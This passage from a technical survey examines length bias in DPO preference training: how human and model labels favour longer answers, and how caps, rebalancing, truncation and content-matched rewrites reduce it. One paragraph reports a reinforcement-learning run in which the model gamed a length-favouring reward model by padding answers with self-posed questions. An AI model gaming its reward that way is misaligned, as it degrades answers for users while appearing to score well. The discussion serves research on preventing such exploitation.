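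Geng and colleagues saw a similar reversal in their experiment with bold section headings. Training on pairs where the chosen response had three headings and the rejected one had two made the model write far more headings than before. When they swapped the labels, the number fell to 1.1 per answer. In both cases, the number of headings moved in the direction of the preference and went well past the number in the chosen responses.

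The direction and size of the change in length depend on the preference pairs and on how the starting model already writes, so the doubling that Park and colleagues measured is not a fixed property of DPO. These later experiments used different data, prompts and starting models, so they do not show whether newer models are more or less prone to length exploitation than Pythia.

### Length in human judgements

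If the direction depends on the pairs, we need to explain why chosen responses are so often longer. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with practising lawyers that bears on how much of the preference for better answers is associated with their length.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers to 30 realistic legal tasks, with instructions to produce excellent, good or intermediate work on six dimensions, such as precision, completeness and depth of analysis. For all 30 tasks, the excellent answers were longest on average and the intermediate ones shortest. A typical excellent answer was about twice as long as an intermediate one. Across 1,530 comparisons, lawyers picked the answer with the higher intended quality 66.9% of the time. But the answer with the higher intended quality was also the longer one in 99.3% of these comparisons, so the lawyers might have been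 judging quality, length or both.

The researchers then reversed the lengths. They kept each excellent answer and had Claude write a new version of the weaker one, with the same quality instructions but a higher word count. If the excellent answer had 2,000 words and the weaker one 1,000, the new version needed about 3,000, which kept the gap the same size but made the weaker answer the longer one. Twelve of the original lawyers then judged 300 of the new pairs, each corresponding to a pair they had judged before.

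| Comparison | Judgements | Excellent answer preferred, original lengths | Excellent answer preferred, reversed lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent against intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Excellent against good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| All | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% |

The overall drop was 26.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval: 11.3 to 41.1). When the weaker answer was longer, the lawyers chose it slightly more often than the excellent one.

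Yang and colleagues use a simple model to divide the original preference into two parts. Let $L$ be the advantage an answer gets from being longer and $Q$ the advantage from everything else:

$$p_{\text{before}} = 0.5 + Q + L, \qquad p_{\text{after}} = 0.5 + Q - L$$

Solving for the two unknowns gives $L = 13.3$ and $Q = 7.0$ percentage points. About 66% of the lawyers' original above-chance preference for the excellent answers is therefore associated with length. The estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval of 5.8% to 56.5% for the remaining share.

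The same lawyer judges the same excellent answer both times, so differences between lawyers or between excellent answers cannot explain the fall. The design also breaks the link between the quality instructions and length, which the original comparisons could not do.

The experiment does not separate a bias towards long answers from a reasonable preference for their content. Some of the 2,000 words Claude added were probably useful legal analysis. The longer "intermediate" answer may therefore have been better than the shorter one, in which case the lawyers were right to change their minds. The model assumes that the reversal changes only the contribution of length, but Yang and colleagues warn that rewriting may have changed the quality too. A control group in which Claude rewrote the weaker answers at their original length would have helped to measure the effect of rewriting itself. Isolating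 length would require two answers with the same substance but different word counts.

The size of the length gap had little effect on how often lawyers preferred the higher-quality answer. They did so 64.0% of the time in the quarter of the original comparisons with the smallest gaps (3 to 337 words) and 65.7% of the time in the quarter with the largest (962 to 3,171 words). Yang and colleagues think the lawyers may have responded more to which answer was longer than to how much longer it was. If so, labels on pairs with modest length gaps can be nearly as biased by length as labels on pairs with large ones.

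*Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) found that clinicians, too, picked systematically longer answers in 26,804 comparisons between language models, without knowing which model had written each answer. In 5,168 of those comparisons, length, clarity and completeness together predicted the clinicians' choices slightly better than ratings of accuracy and harmlessness did (pseudo-$R^2$ of 0.588 versus 0.551).

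The first of those figures cannot be read as the effect of length, because clarity and completeness, which the clinicians rated, are legitimate reasons to prefer an answer. More worryingly, the clinicians gave a failing score for accuracy to 49.6% of the longer responses and 24.1% of the shorter ones. This suggests that length was a poor guide to correctness, but the gap may also reflect harder questions, which tend to produce longer answers. Elhassan and colleagues did not manipulate length, so their study shows that a large group of experts has this preference but not what causes it.

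Neither study trained a model on its comparisons. If a developer turned the original legal comparisons into preference pairs, the longer answer would be chosen in about two-thirds of them. That is a larger share than in any of the three datasets Singhal and colleagues studied.

### Length in labels from a language model

When a language model supplies the labels, researchers can study the effect of labelling more directly, because they can relabel a whole dataset without changing its text. Geng and colleagues, who had already labelled the larger model's response in each pair as better, had GPT-4o label the same pairs and trained a second model on its choices. GPT-4o chose the larger model's response in 80.5% of pairs, so the two training sets differed only in the labels for the remaining fifth.

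On the AlpacaEval 2 prompts, the model trained with GPT-4o's labels wrote answers about 200 characters (roughly 30 to 40 words) longer than the model trained with labels based on size. Across eleven benchmarks the two models performed about equally well, averaging 62.9 with GPT-4o's labels and 63.4 with the labels based on size. The model trained with GPT-4o's labels scored clearly higher on TruthfulQA (62.4 against 57.7), which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, but lower on AlpacaEval 2. Geng and colleagues think GPT-4o favoured longer responses when it labelled the pairs, that training passed this preference on to the model, and that AlpacaEval's length correction then lowered the model's score.

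This is good evidence that labels alone can change how much a model writes, since both models trained on the same text. The explanation is plausible but less certain, because Geng and colleagues base it on earlier findings about language-model judges and on output lengths rather than on a count of how often GPT-4o chose the longer response in the disputed pairs. GPT-4o may also have preferred some longer responses because they were more complete.

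The 200 characters are also only the difference between two labelling methods. They do not measure the whole effect of length in either dataset, because labels based on model size can introduce their own length gap, as they did in the Olmo team's data.

### Datasets with almost no average gap

A developer checking a dataset for length bias will probably start by comparing the average lengths of chosen and rejected responses. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, did this for HH. Chosen responses averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a difference of less than 2%. Most pairs differed little in length, but a few differed greatly. Oprea and Bâra describe the length bias as consistent but modest.

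They also tested how much length helps a reward model predict the labellers' choices. Adding length as a separate input raised the model's accuracy from 72% to 75%. Adding a toxicity score helped more, raising it to 78%.

The percentage difference in length is small for HH, yet it is one of the two datasets on which Park and colleagues' models learned to write answers twice as long. The percentage is small partly because of how length was counted. An average of 956 characters is far too long for responses of about 80 tokens, so the count apparently includes the earlier conversation, which is the same for both responses. This shared text lowers the percentage but not the absolute difference, which Oprea and Bâra put at 2.87 words per pair. Their figure agrees well with the 3.9 tokens that Park and colleagues found.

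The answers from Park and colleagues' model almost doubled in length in a tenth of an epoch, or roughly 16,000 of HH's 160,800 training pairs. An average length gap of three words between the two answers in a pair was enough to produce this increase.

The toy model in which training can change only the probability of stopping helps to explain why. The loss is lowest when the average of $G\,\sigma(-\beta\delta G)$ over all pairs is zero, where $G$ is the length gap of a pair and $\delta$ is the increase in the log-probability of carrying on after each token. When the margins are small, $\sigma(-z)$ is close to $\tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{z}{4}$, and solving for $\delta$ gives

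$$\delta \approx \frac{2\,\mathbb{E}[G]}{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[G^2]}$$

The push towards longer responses depends on the average length gap between preferred and rejected responses, divided by the average squared gap. Large gaps in both directions weaken this push, because a model that favoured length too strongly would do badly on pairs where a much shorter response won. A small average gap is therefore more worrying when all the gaps are small, since length then predicts the winner more consistently.

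For a rough calculation, suppose that the lengths of the two responses in a pair are independent. The standard deviations in HH then give an average squared gap of about 10,900. With $\beta = 0.1$, $\delta$ is about 0.007, which would raise a model's average length from 78 tokens to about 175. With $\beta = 0.5$, the average would rise to only 88 tokens.

In TL;DR the average gap is smaller, at 2.7 tokens, but the lengths vary much less, so the average squared gap is only about 380. $\delta$ is about twenty times as large as in HH, and the toy model would never stop writing. The real models did stop, so the formula cannot predict length, partly because training usually ends long before the loss reaches its minimum. It is still useful for comparing datasets, and it shows that the one with the smaller average gap can push a model harder towards longer responses. Responses to the same prompt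 probably also have similar lengths, which would make the squared gaps smaller than this calculation assumes and the push stronger.

An average can also hide gaps that cancel out. Suppose the chosen response is 50 tokens longer than the rejected one for open questions and 50 tokens shorter for requests that the model should refuse. If the two kinds of prompt are equally common, the average gap is zero. The model can still learn to write long answers to open questions and short refusals, because its response depends on the prompt. To notice this, a developer would have to measure the gap separately for each kind of prompt.

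## Limiting the length difference within a pair

A developer can reduce a length gap in a preference dataset without writing new responses. They can drop pairs whose responses differ too much in length, measured as a difference in tokens or as a ratio, or rebalance the dataset so that the shorter response wins as often as the longer one. They can also keep every pair but cut both responses to the same length.

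### Difference caps and ratio caps

A difference cap keeps a pair only if the longer response has at most $c$ more tokens than the shorter one. A ratio cap keeps it only if the length ratio, the longer length divided by the shorter, is at most $\rho$:

$$\big|\,|y_w| - |y_l|\,\big| \le c \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{\max(|y_w|, |y_l|)}{\min(|y_w|, |y_l|)} \le \rho$$

The table applies a 100-token difference cap and a ratio cap of 1.5 to four pairs.

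| Lengths in tokens | Difference | Ratio | 100-token cap | Ratio cap of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 150 | 90 | 2.5 | keep | drop |
| 200 and 260 | 60 | 1.3 | keep | keep |
| 900 and 1,010 | 110 | 1.12 | drop | keep |
| 2,000 and 2,900 | 900 | 1.45 | drop | keep |

The caps' results differ most for very short and very long responses. The difference cap allows a pair of 60 and 150 tokens, even though the longer answer is two and a half times as long and probably contains much more. It excludes a pair of 900 and 1,010 tokens, which may differ by only a single paragraph.

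For the standard DPO loss, the difference in tokens matters more than the ratio, because a pair's initial effect on length is proportional to that difference. A pair with responses of 2,000 and 2,900 tokens has ten times the initial effect of a pair with responses of 60 and 150 tokens, although its ratio is much lower. A ratio cap suits datasets of short responses, where 100 tokens could be most of an answer. If some responses are long, the dataset also needs a cap on the difference.

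### The direction of the remaining gap

Neither cap depends on which response won. If the chosen response is always 50 tokens longer, every pair passes a 100-token cap, and the model can still lower its loss on every pair by writing longer responses. The bias can also be strong when the gap is small. The lawyers in the JudgmentBench experiment favoured the longer answer about as often when the lengths were close as when they were far apart.

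A made-up dataset of 1,000 pairs shows how the methods differ. The chosen response is 50 tokens longer in 400 pairs and 50 tokens shorter in 200. It is 400 tokens longer in 300 pairs and 400 tokens shorter in 100. Rebalancing here means randomly dropping pairs with a longer chosen response until they are as common as pairs with a shorter one.

| Selection | Pairs left | Chosen response longer | Average gap (tokens) |
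|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 70% | +90 |
| Drop gaps over 100 tokens in either direction | 600 | 67% | +17 |
| Drop a pair only if the chosen response is over 100 tokens longer | 700 | 57% | −43 |
| Rebalance | 600 | 50% | +17 |
| Drop gaps over 100 tokens in either direction, then rebalance | 400 | 50% | 0 |

The one-sided cap reverses the average length gap because it removes pairs whose preferred response is much longer but keeps those whose preferred response is much shorter. Rebalancing equalises the number of pairs won by longer and shorter responses but not the size of their length differences, so an average gap of 17 tokens remains. Capping and then rebalancing brings the average to zero, but only because all the remaining gaps happen to be the same size, and it discards 60% of the data.

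A smaller average length gap does not guarantee that the model ends up writing less. In the earlier toy model of stopping, large gaps in both directions restrain the push towards length, and the two-sided cap removes them. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss is lowest when the log-probability of carrying on has risen by about 0.13, compared with about 0.03 without the cap. At the start of training, however, the cap reduces the average push towards length to about a fifth of its uncapped value. A cap therefore slows the growth in length, and how much it helps depends on how long training lasts.

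### Olmo 3's 100-token limit

*Olmo 3* is the main production example of a cap on the length difference. The Olmo team used one for Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers without first writing out its reasoning. Both the pairs judged by GPT and the pairs that matched a larger model's response with a smaller model's had a length bias. The chosen response was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one in a fifth of the GPT-judged pairs, and at least 564 tokens longer in a fifth of the others.

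The team may have widened this gap when it increased the contrast in quality within pairs. Its first GPT-judged pairs came mostly from strong models and brought no improvement over an older dataset, probably because the two responses were too similar. The team then included responses from weak models for every prompt and used the worst-scoring response as the rejected one. This raised the average over nine benchmarks from 55.4 to 57.4, but it may also have made the rejected responses shorter, because smaller models tend to write less.

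The team limited the difference to 100 tokens only in the chat and multi-turn parts of the data, because it considered longer responses helpful for reasoning tasks but long-winded answers a nuisance in ordinary conversation. To choose the limit, it built datasets with several cutoffs and picked the best checkpoint for each. It then chose between these checkpoints by weighing performance against length and by informally reading the outputs, which it calls "vibe tests".

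The team describes the results without giving numbers. The cap shortened answers substantially and lowered scores on the mathematics benchmarks AIME and MATH, but people who read the outputs almost always preferred the capped model's answers. The lower scores are surprising because the team had not capped the mathematics pairs. Apparently the model learned from the chat pairs to write less and did so in mathematics too. If so, a developer cannot limit a cap's effect to the prompts it covers.

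The loss in benchmark scores was temporary. After DPO, the team trained the models further with reinforcement learning. The run that started from the length-controlled model improved more steadily and ended with better performance than the run that started from a higher-scoring model without length control. The team conjectures that length control helped the 7-billion-parameter model because reinforcement learning allowed only about 8,000 tokens per response, and a concise model could use that space better. The comparison appears to involve only two starting models, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive.

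### A five-word limit for short stories

Length bias can also favour the shorter response. *Diverse, not Short* (Deshpande, Ghose and colleagues, 2025) used DPO to make models write more varied text, and found that shorter passages score higher on common measures of diversity. A developer who selects pairs for diversity can therefore unintentionally train the model to write shorter responses.

They asked Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-2-7B for five-sentence stories containing three given words, then asked each model to redraft its story with less repetition. The redraft became the chosen response and the first draft the rejected one. From 200,000 such pairs per model, they kept those that met four conditions:

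- The redraft's quality, as scored by a reward model, was at least the median for first drafts.
- The redraft scored higher for quality than its own first draft.
- The redraft was more diverse than its first draft.
- The two differed in length by at most five words.

Just over 3,000 pairs passed, and the models trained on the 3,000 with the largest gain in diversity. The table compares these pairs with the unfiltered pairs and with pairs from DivPO, an earlier method that selects for diversity without a length limit. A negative gap means the chosen response is shorter.

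| Selection | Pairs | Average gap (words) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 200,000 | −0.7 | 11.3 |
| DivPO | 3,000 | −49.9 | 17.5 |
| Diverse, not Short | 3,000 | −1.4 | 2.9 |

The five-word limit prevented nearly all of the 50-word gap that appeared with DivPO. Models trained on the length-limited pairs became more diverse on four creative tasks, with small gains or losses in quality.

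However, length became a better guide to which story was chosen after the limit was applied, because the average gap is now almost half a standard deviation, compared with 6% of one before filtering. Diversity scores probably favour the shorter story even when the two differ by only a few words. A gap of 1.4 words is unlikely to matter in a run of 3,000 pairs, but a developer who trains for longer should check the direction of the gap even after a very strict cap.

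### Gap size when longer answers are the goal

Some developers want the chosen response to be longer. *Thinking Preference Optimization* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses DPO to make models reason at greater length. Its method, ThinkPO, pairs long chosen solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with short rejected ones from a smaller mathematics model. For one model, average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 55.3% to 57.4%, and answers got longer on all five. The paper's headline improvement of 8.6% is the average of the percentage changes on the five benchmarks, and most of it comes from two extra correct answers on AIME, which has only 30 questions.

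ThinkPO tested whether the size of the length difference matters by training Bespoke-Stratos-7B, a model that already wrote long solutions, separately on three sets of 1,000 pairs drawn from its data.

| Average gap | MATH500 | AIME | GPQA | GSM8K | Olympiad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before ThinkPO | 84.0 | 20.0 | 37.9 | 92.9 | 44.1 | 55.8 |
| 621 | 84.2 | 26.7 | 40.9 | 92.9 | 46.1 | 58.2 |
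| 1,525 | 81.8 | 13.3 | 41.9 | 92.9 | 45.9 | 55.2 |
| 4,758 | 84.0 | 16.7 | 38.9 | 93.0 | 45.9 | 55.7 |

The set with the smallest gaps did best overall. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model learns more easily when the two responses are more alike, and that very large gaps may hinder learning.

The evidence for this is thin, because most of the lead comes from AIME, where the three trained models solved 8, 4 and 5 problems. Without AIME, their averages are 66.0, 65.6 and 65.5. The pairs with the largest gaps may also come from harder problems, which need longer solutions. The experiment suggests that a developer who wants long answers loses little by leaving out the pairs with the most extreme gaps. Even the smallest average gap in the experiment is about six times Olmo 3's limit.

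### Rebalancing which response wins

A developer can change how often the longer response is chosen instead of limiting the length gap within pairs. The developer can drop some of the pairs with a longer chosen response, add pairs with a shorter one, or lower the scores of long responses before choosing between responses.

In *Holistic Capability Preservation*, the Ling Team at Ant Group (2025) used a strong version of this for Ring-Lite-Distill, a small reasoning model that tends to repeat itself. For about 20,000 pairs, the team chose the rejected responses using rules such as favouring longer outputs. It reports better formatting and performance after DPO. However, it also selected against repetitive text and added 3,000 hand-curated pairs, so it is unclear how much the length rule contributed.

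*Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) tested a length penalty on the reward-model scores that decide which response is chosen. Even with the best setting, answers became only a little shorter and performance got worse, and further rounds of training did not change this.

*From Production Traffic to Post-Training*, by a team at T-Tech, reports the most detailed negative result. The team trained Qwen3-8B in several ways and measured win rates and answer lengths on a public Russian benchmark and on requests from the company's platform.

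| Model | Public benchmark: win rate | Tokens | In-house: win rate | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.4% | 1,116 | 52.2% | 221 |
| After SFT | 74.9% | 1,388 | 54.8% | 308 |
| SFT, then DPO | 85.1% | 2,064 | 57.4% | 384 |
| SFT, then DPO with rebalanced pairs | 85.6% | 2,010 | 57.1% | 375 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning with length and KL penalties | 86.0% | 1,220 | 58.3% | 320 |

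The T-Tech team says DPO "nearly doubled" the average response length on the public benchmark, but its own figures show a 49% increase. Responses were 85% longer than those of the original Qwen3-8B, but part of that increase came from SFT. On in-house requests, DPO lengthened answers by 25%. A separate DPO run on instruction-following data also made answers about 50% longer, without improving how well the model followed instructions.

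The team then rebalanced the training set to favour shorter chosen responses, but this had a negligible effect, removing only 54 of the 676 tokens that DPO had added on the public benchmark and 9 of the 76 it had added in-house. The paper describes the rebalancing only briefly, so it is uncertain why the effect was so small. The length difference may have been larger in pairs where the longer response was chosen than in pairs where the shorter one was, as in the made-up dataset. The chosen responses may also have had a more detailed style that the model learned regardless of length. Balancing by length had also failed on one of the datasets that Singhal and colleagues used for reward models.

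Reinforcement learning solved the problem only after the team added restrictions. They used GRPO, a method in which the model generates new answers during training and a reward model scores them. At first this made things worse, because the reward model favoured long text and the language model began adding its own questions and answering them. The team then reduced the reward for answers that were long compared with a larger Qwen model's answers to the same prompt, and made the KL penalty ten times stronger. Answers on the public benchmark became shorter than after SFT, and the win rate was slightly higher than after DPO.

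This penalty applies to the answers the model writes, whereas rebalancing changes only the pairs it learns from. That may explain much of the difference, although the T-Tech team also changed the training method. The experiment tested rebalancing rather than a cap on the length difference, so it does not contradict the Olmo team's finding that a cap shortened answers.

### Cutting both responses to equal length

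*Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) proposes POET (prefix-oriented equal-length training), which removes the length gap without discarding any pairs. POET truncates the longer response to the length of the shorter one, $k = \min(|y_w|, |y_l|)$. In the earlier example of a 90-token chosen response and a 60-token rejected one, the chosen response loses its last 30 tokens. Both sums in the margin then have 60 terms, so the part of the margin that depends on the length gap is zero.

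POET trains on response openings of many different lengths. Its main purpose is to give more weight to the first tokens, which influence everything that follows, rather than to control length.

Labellers judged the whole responses, so cutting a pair is safe only if the chosen response is already better at the point of the cut. The paper supports cutting with a theorem that comparing openings of equal length leads to the same optimal model as comparing whole responses. In its measurements of opening quality, the chosen response was on average better from early on, and its lead grew with the length of the opening, but at a slowing rate. Individual pairs can still be exceptions. If a long proof beat a short one because it included the final step, POET may remove that step and keep the label.

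POET can also change how the model learns when to stop. In the toy model, each full response stops exactly once, and the two stops cancel out of the margin. After the cut, the shorter response still has its ending but the longer one breaks off. If the marker that ends a response counts as a token, every pair with a longer chosen response directly teaches the model not to stop at that point. This effect comes from a single token and does not grow with the length gap, but it still favours longer answers if most of the chosen responses were longer. Leaving out the end marker avoids this but also removes the pairs' direct evidence about when to stop.

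### What filtering removes

How much data a cap removes depends on the dataset. A 100-token cap would remove almost nothing from TL;DR, where responses average under 40 tokens, even though the small, consistent length gap within its pairs may push a model more strongly towards longer responses than the gap in HH does. The same cap would remove more than a fifth of the pairs in the Olmo team's unfiltered data. A developer therefore has to choose the cap based on how widely lengths vary in the dataset.

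Stricter limits leave fewer pairs. Deshpande and colleagues would have preferred exactly equal lengths, but too few pairs qualified, and even exact matching would not constrain the length of the trained model's answers. If the length differences in their data roughly follow a normal distribution, the five-word limit alone would keep about a third of the 200,000 candidates, so most of the reduction to 3,000 would have come from the other conditions. A developer who can generate more responses could recover some of the lost prompts by sampling several responses to each and pairing ones of similar length.

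A cap on length difference removes pairs for some kinds of prompt more often than for others. If a user asks for a complete packing list for a two-week trek, a strong model might list forty items and a weak one ten, so the pair may fail the cap. A pair of answers to a question about a country's capital will probably pass. After filtering, the dataset has too few prompts that need a long answer. In the pairs that remain for such prompts, the rejected response is nearly as long as the chosen one, so its fault is more likely to be an error or padding than an omission. The model is therefore trained on few pairs in which a response was rejected for being incomplete.

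Rebalancing has a related problem, because it treats every extra win for the longer response as bias. *BA-DPO* (2026) proposes a version of DPO that estimates the bias during training, and tests it on MultiPref, a human-labelled dataset. Counting every win for the longer response as bias gave an estimate of 0.99. The estimate learned during training was lower, at 0.69 to 0.81 depending on model size, which suggests some of those wins were deserved.

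Overcorrection can also reverse the bias. In the same experiments, a length penalty in the loss removed 77% to 89% of the length that DPO had added, but the trained model favoured the shorter response in held-out pairs that differed in length. Data selection can have the same effect if it removes too many pairs in which the preferred response is longer, as the one-sided cap did in the made-up dataset.

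A developer can detect these problems by comparing the share of pairs that survive filtering for each kind of prompt, and the average length gap before and after filtering. The Olmo team capped the length difference only in chat and multi-turn pairs, which protected the reasoning data from selective loss. But chat datasets also contain requests that need a long answer, and the cap may still remove pairs for those requests.

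## Content-matched rewrites and ties

A filter can only select from existing pairs, and it tends to discard prompts that need long answers. Rewriting creates new pairs, so those prompts can stay in the dataset. The developer has a language model rewrite an existing response so that the two versions differ in one chosen way.

Researchers rewrite responses for three purposes. Some improve a response and use the better version as the chosen one. Others change the length but keep the content, which isolates the effect of length on a model. Still others treat two equally good versions as a tie and train on the pair with a randomly assigned preference label. Much of the evidence comes from reward models, so it applies to DPO only indirectly, for example when a reward model labels the pairs.

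### Revising a response to improve it

Two independent answers to the same prompt differ in many ways, most of them unrelated to why one is better. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* that these irrelevant differences make it hard for a model to learn from a pair why one answer is better. Their method, CLAIR (Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions), produces pairs with fewer of them.

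CLAIR starts with a prompt and a response from the model to be trained, in this case Llama-3-8B-Instruct. GPT-4 Turbo then revises the response in the role of a teacher correcting a student's answer. It is instructed to make the answer clearer, more correct and more engaging with as few changes as possible, to copy whatever needs no correction, and not to mention that the text is a revision. The revision becomes the chosen response and the original becomes the rejected one. No judge confirms that the revision is better. The team discarded revisions that broke the required format or changed the length too much, which left 29,000 pairs from 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts.

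In one example, the user supplies a table of five restaurants, and Llama's answer says at one point that only two are in Paris. The revision corrects this to three and keeps the answer's outline, but it also adds a remark about Paris as a culinary capital that doesn't fix any error. The instruction to be more engaging probably encourages additions like this.

The team compared CLAIR with three other ways of building pairs from the same prompts:

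- **On-policy judge:** Llama writes two responses and GPT-4 Turbo picks the better one.
- **Off-policy judge:** both responses come from other models, using the existing UltraFeedback labels. About 80% of the chosen responses came from models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct.
- **Stronger preferred:** GPT-4 Turbo writes the chosen response from scratch, and Llama writes the rejected one.

They trained Llama for 18 epochs on each dataset with several losses, including DPO and their own APO-zero, which explicitly raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The table shows changes in score on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers, where Llama started at 41.45%. "Best" is the highest of the 18 checkpoints and "mean" is their average, both in percentage points. Length is the change in characters per answer on AlpacaEval 2.

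| Pairs | DPO: best | DPO: mean | DPO: length | APO-zero: best | APO-zero: mean | APO-zero: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | +0.55 | −1.68 | +966 | +7.65 | +2.93 | +520 |
| On-policy judge | +4.00 | +0.56 | +341 | +4.65 | +0.02 | +484 |
| Off-policy judge | +1.10 | −0.74 | −158 | +0.80 | −1.99 | −395 |
| Stronger preferred | −5.00 | −6.94 | +597 | −1.70 | −2.72 | +243 |

CLAIR's headline gain of 7.65 points depends on APO-zero. With DPO, the same pairs barely raised the score at the best checkpoint and lowered it on average, while the on-policy judge's pairs raised it by 4 points. On a later version of the benchmark with different questions, DPO did about equally well with both sets of pairs (best gains of 5.05 and 5.20). The best-checkpoint figures are somewhat optimistic because the team chose each checkpoint by its score on the test itself.

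The comparison with "stronger preferred" is more favourable to CLAIR. In both datasets, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen responses and Llama the rejected ones, yet training on revisions scored 5.6 points higher than training on fresh answers with DPO and 9.4 points higher with APO-zero. Keeping the chosen response close to the rejected one therefore seems to help, beyond the benefit of having a stronger model write it. The CLAIR pairs are the most alike of the four datasets on measures of shared text.

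However, CLAIR does not control length. After DPO training on its pairs, the model wrote answers 966 characters longer than before, the largest increase of the four DPO runs. If most revisions add a sentence or two, the chosen response is nearly always slightly longer than the rejected one, the pattern that most strongly favoured length in the earlier toy model. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest that developers could design the reviser not to lengthen responses.

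### Changing the length and keeping the content

Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, use two kinds of rewrite to find and correct length bias in a reward model. A content-fixed rewrite keeps the meaning of a response but matches its length to that of the other response in the pair, by adding or removing filler, redundant phrases and repeated sentences. A length-fixed rewrite keeps the length but changes the content, for example by removing details or substituting other information.

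They check length by sorting responses into five bands, from very short to very long, and treating two responses in the same band as equally long. This standard is loose for the longest band, which has no upper limit. They check meaning with a classifier that predicts whether the rewrite preserves the original content.

Rewriting responses at different lengths while keeping their content fixed shows whether the reward model's preference depends on length. Suppose the model prefers a long response A to a shorter response B. The team rewrites each at several other lengths and repeats the comparison. If the preference reverses more than half the time, they count the pair as length-biased. With three versions of A and three of B, that means at least four reversals out of six.

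For each biased pair, the team adds two kinds of training example:

- A′, a version of A shortened to match B, loses to B.
- A″, a version of A with worse content but the same length, loses to A.

Together these pairs train the reward model to score B above A, and A above its degraded version. Kim and colleagues leave ties out of training. They report that the retrained reward model had less length bias and that a language model trained with it wrote more concise answers.

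The label for A′ and B is questionable because it relies on the reward model's change of preference. If the shortening removed a useful detail, the reward model would be right to prefer B to A′, but that would not show that B is better than the full A. The procedure would then misclassify a good preference as length bias. The content classifier reduces this risk but cannot eliminate it.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, also work with reward models, but they always use the rewrite as the rejected response. They study length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness. For each bias, they take pairs in which neither response shows it and have GPT-4o rewrite the rejected response to show it. For length, they tell GPT-4o to make the response longer and change nothing else. They keep the original chosen response, so each training example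 for length pairs it with a padded version of the rejected one. It is unclear how they select these pairs, because they count the longer response in a pair as biased, and in nearly every pair one response is longer.

Four reward models scored answers to 100 questions, each in a longer and a shorter version. They scored the longer version higher 60.1% of the time, while the majority of human raters preferred it only 33.7% of the time. After further training on 1,000 rewritten pairs, the reward models' preference for the longer version fell by 15.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval: 0.7 to 29.7). But they disagreed with the human majority only 3.4 points less often, and the confidence interval ranges from a 17.8-point improvement to an 11-point deterioration. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. The training therefore reduced the reward models' preference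 for longer answers, but may not have made them better at identifying which long answers people like.

Because the biased version is always the rejected one, this method teaches models to penalise the bias rather than ignore it. A mild penalty on added length suits these raters, who usually preferred the shorter version. For flattery, the reward models already chose the biased version less often than people did, and training widened the difference. In DPO, the length examples would work like ordinary pairs in which the rejected response is longer, so adding too many could make the model too terse.

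*Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling* treats length as something a prompt can ask for. It starts from the observation that models with a strong length bias still follow explicit length instructions poorly. Its reward model, Rc-BT, therefore learns to distinguish human preferences about content from whether a response meets a length requirement. Rc-DPO applies the same approach to DPO. Length remains a legitimate reason to prefer a response when the user has asked for a particular length.

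### How DPO learns a feature that should not matter

Content-matched pairs address two causes of length bias. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, identify both using a simplified language model, in which the log-probability of a response is a weighted sum of its features plus a constant for each prompt. Core features determine how good the response is. Spurious features, which in this analysis include length, do not affect quality but may predict which response was chosen.

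Let $\Delta\phi$ be the features of the chosen response minus those of the rejected one, and let $\theta$ be the change in the feature weights since the start of training. The margin is then $m = \beta\,\theta^\top\Delta\phi$. For small margins, the DPO loss is approximately

$$-\log\sigma(m) \approx \log 2 - \frac{m}{2} + \frac{m^2}{8}$$

and the average of this expression over the dataset is lowest at

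$$\theta = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\Sigma^{-1}\mu, \qquad \mu = \mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi], \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^\top].$$

$\mu$ contains the average difference in each feature, and $\Sigma$ contains the average products of those differences. If length is the only feature, the formula reduces to $2\,\mathbb{E}[G]/(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[G^2])$, the expression for the push towards length from the toy model of stopping.

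A spurious feature can gain weight through its own average difference, as length did in the earlier example. It can also gain weight through its correlation with core features, even if its average difference is zero.

An example with two features, quality and length, illustrates the effect of correlation. Both are in arbitrary units:

$$\mu = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma = \begin{pmatrix}2 & 0.6\\ 0.6 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1}\mu = \frac{1}{1.64}\begin{pmatrix}1\\-0.6\end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix}0.61\\-0.37\end{pmatrix}$$

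Chosen responses are better than rejected ones by 1 on average. The 0.6 means that the chosen response tends to be longer in pairs where it is much better. Although the average length gap is zero, DPO gives length a negative weight and so learns to favour shorter responses.

This happens because the approximate loss, which equals $(m-2)^2/8$ plus a constant, is lowest when every pair has a margin of 2. If the model used only quality, pairs with a large quality difference would exceed this margin and pairs with a small difference would fall short. The pairs that exceed it tend to have longer chosen responses, so a negative weight on length brings the margins closer together.

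In this example, the weight on length would be zero if the chosen response were longer by 0.3 on average:

$$\Sigma^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0.3\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.5\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

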